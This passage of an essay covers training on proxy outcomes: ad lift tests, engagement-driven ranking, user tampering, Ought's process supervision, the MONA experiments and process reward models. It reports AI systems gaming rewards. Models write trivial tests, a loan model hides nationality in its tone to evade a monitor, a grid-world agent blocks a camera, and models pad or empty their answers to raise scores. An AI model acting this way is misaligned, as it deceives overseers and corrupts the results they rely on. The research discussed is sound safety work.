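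### What platforms offered by 2026

Google runs such experiments for advertisers under the name Conversion Lift. PPC Land's *Google lowers incrementality testing threshold to $5,000 for advertisers* reports that Google lowered the minimum budget in 2025. In *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*, Google also asks for 1,000 conversions and describes results at this level as "directional", with less than 90% confidence. This caution is justified, because detecting a 5% lift with 80% probability, using two equal groups and the usual 95% threshold, takes about 13,000 conversions. The tests also support imported offline sales only if the advertiser uploads customers' contact details, so a company that sends only click IDs can't use the tests to measure its ads' effect on those sales.

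Search Engine Land works through a $5,000 test in which the ads appear to raise conversions by 20%. The result isn't close to significant (p ≈ 0.50). Thirty sales against 25 would give about the same p-value. Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains that Google can make small tests more informative by combining their results with those of the advertiser's earlier tests.

Combining a new test with older ones can make an estimate more precise, but the precision may come mostly from the older tests. If earlier campaigns had an average lift of 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding the 20% result would move the estimate only to about 11%. The probability that the ads had any positive effect would rise from 84% to 88%. If the new campaign differs from the old ones, the advertiser would learn little about it from such a test.

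Meta lets advertisers make extra sales the goal of bidding. Its standard setting credits the last ad a buyer clicked within seven days or, if there was no click, saw within one day. The alternative, *incremental attribution*, optimizes for conversions that Meta determines would not have happened without the ad, according to *Beyond Last Click*, a guide by the advertising agency Logical Position. Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details* reports that the setting relies on models and is available for some campaigns aimed at sales, leads or engagement.

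This is a better goal than attributed sales, but it has to be predicted, because nobody can observe whether a particular buyer would have bought without the ad. If Gordon and colleagues are right, the models need to learn from randomised experiments, since even Facebook's detailed logs weren't enough. The same applies to the kind of model Google uses by default to divide credit, which Google says it calibrates with "incrementality signals". An advertiser with enough sales can check either system with its own lift test.

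### Staying and benefiting

Retention raises a different problem, because the company can measure it accurately and still misread it. One member keeps a subscription because the programmes are good, another has forgotten to cancel, and a third stays up watching until two in the morning and regrets it. All three look the same in the billing records. An experiment can show that a feature made more people stay, but not which of these reasons kept them.

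Evidence about a similar gap comes from Twitter, now X. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

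Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets, made people spend more time on the platform than showing tweets chronologically did. But participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side. A company that used time spent as its true outcome would have counted this ranking as a success.

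Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each reader rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially and readers' exposure to their own side did not increase.

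The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. They also rated tweets immediately after reading them, so the study compares two fast signals and doesn't measure anyone's later well-being. It does show that more use of a product is weak evidence that people want the content they see there.

### Recommenders that change people's tastes

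Asking people much later whether they are satisfied has its own weakness, because the recommender may have changed what satisfies them.

Imagine a member with broad tastes who enjoys 60% of a service's suggestions. The service could show this person almost nothing but true crime. For three months the member enjoys only 40% of the suggestions, but then develops a taste for the genre and enjoys 90%. Counting each month's share as its reward, the totals are:

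| | First month | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Varied suggestions | 0.6 | 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 |
| True crime | 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.3 |

A recommender trained on one month's satisfaction would keep the suggestions varied. One trained on the whole year's satisfaction would narrow the member's tastes, because predictable people are easier to please. The longer-term outcome creates an incentive that the short-term one didn't. A survey at the end of the year wouldn't reveal a problem either, since the member would by then enjoy true crime. Whether the change was harmful depends on whether we use the member's judgement from before the change or after it.

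Researchers call deliberate or learned influence of this kind *user tampering*. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a special case of reward hacking. The incentive is easy to demonstrate in theory, but its size in real recommenders is uncertain. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that a ranking has shown them, so over time the ranking affects even their chronological feeds. But they also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between political camps after periods of up to three months. Those experiments couldn't capture slower effects, such as authors learning to write what ranks well.

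A long-running control group with a different recommender could show whether tastes have changed, but not which tastes are better for the people who have them.

### Rewarding steps that a person can judge

Some researchers conclude that systems shouldn't train on distant results at all. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued for supervising a system's *process*, the steps it takes and the reasons for them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had ever operated, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Similarly, a person can judge a literature review by how it searched for studies and which ones it excluded, without waiting to see if its conclusion holds up.

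Ought gives the example of an AI system that advises a business on products and hiring. If it were trained on outcomes, it would learn to recommend whatever had led to high returns. Training on process would instead teach it to recommend decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools, judged good in advance.

Ought has two reasons for preferring the second version. First, for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead or planning a career, outcome data are hard or impossible to get, so a method that needs them will improve AI mainly at tasks with quick results, such as keeping people engaged. Second, a capable system trained on outcomes has an incentive to game the measurement. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to a high score, Ought expects a strong enough optimizer to do it eventually. Cursor's Composer, which sent invalid requests to avoid being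 marked down, is a mild example. Ought argues for its position but doesn't report an experiment.

### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for

reward now + expected rewards from later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

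reward now + an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later

The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer, a person or another model. Training doesn't reward a step for later benefits the overseer doesn't foresee.

In the first experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole task. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 1.0 against easy tests and 0.6 against thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 when training the model to write tests, which gives the model no incentive to make them easier. In the actual experiment, ordinary training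 produced trivial tests, high measured rewards and poor code. MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This model was more accurate than it could have been without that information. With MONA, accuracy stayed at about the highest level possible without it, and changing the applicant's nationality did not change the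 decisions.

The third experiment used a simple grid world in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so a program that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rechecked the published data from a neural-network version. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

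The tasks are small and artificial, and the two that used language models had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues designed them to make this kind of cheating possible, so the results show that MONA can remove the incentive to cheat, but not how often that incentive arises in practice.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the overseer's judgement with a real result. They had a separate, unchanging model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints improved the other model's decisions. The researchers therefore say that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on what it led to.

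MONA therefore conflicts with hindsight feedback, in which raters see the consequences before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can reduce flattery, which MONA doesn't prevent because flattery takes only a single answer. They still expect advance approval, combined with other methods against flattery, to be safer for systems that can outthink their overseers. But advance approval is a forecast, and in the simulated shop, training on customers' forecasts produced a chatbot that misled them. MONA guards against schemes spread over several steps, but it doesn't help if one persuasive step can fool the overseer.

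A system trained with MONA also misses good strategies that people can't recognise. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and advise better monitoring first.

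A practical version would also need an overseer that doesn't already know the right answer. Heath tried this by training models to judge each step in the grid world. The best run had no camera-blocking, but the program did what it should in only 11.9% of cases. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might have raised the success rate or brought the camera-blocking back.

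### Approval of steps as a proxy

The main objection to supervising process is that judgements of each step are another proxy. Developers already use *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits them with good results in mathematics and notes that they give more frequent feedback than scoring only the final answer. It also warns that a model can learn to write steps that sound right.

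Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only such scores. Its scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but fewer than 4% of its answers were correct. About 43% of the rise came from changes in style. In similar experiments, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that one trained model ended up giving empty answers that still scored highly, and *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that padded their solutions with extra steps.

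In these experiments, other models did the scoring, and a careful person would have noticed an empty answer. But a company that trains on millions of answers can't have a person check every step, so it would probably need automatic overseers with similar weaknesses. The experiments also don't test MONA's central claim, which is about schemes spread over several steps.

Training on outcomes also has a better record of producing capable systems than supervising the process. Ought conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained from start to finish on outcomes had replaced more structured ones and worked much better. It described MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games or being given the rules. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct final answers and a required format,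 without scoring the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A commenter on Ought's post concluded from such results that if human supervision is limited, it may be better used to specify the outcome more precisely than to check complicated processes.

However, a game has a clear winner and a competition problem has a known answer, both available as soon as the attempt ends. Success in these settings is strong evidence for training on outcomes that are quick and hard to fake, but much weaker evidence for training on profit after three months or a career after five years. The wholesale simulation, which did train on a distant result, produced a profit gain too small to distinguish from chance.

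Ought also describes a compromise for its business adviser. The system proposes only decisions that a person would approve in advance, and a model trained on long-term results chooses among those that look about equally good. The selection effect behind Goodhart's law applies here too, because the more proposals there are, the more likely the model is to pick one with a flaw that the person can't see but that raises the predicted result.
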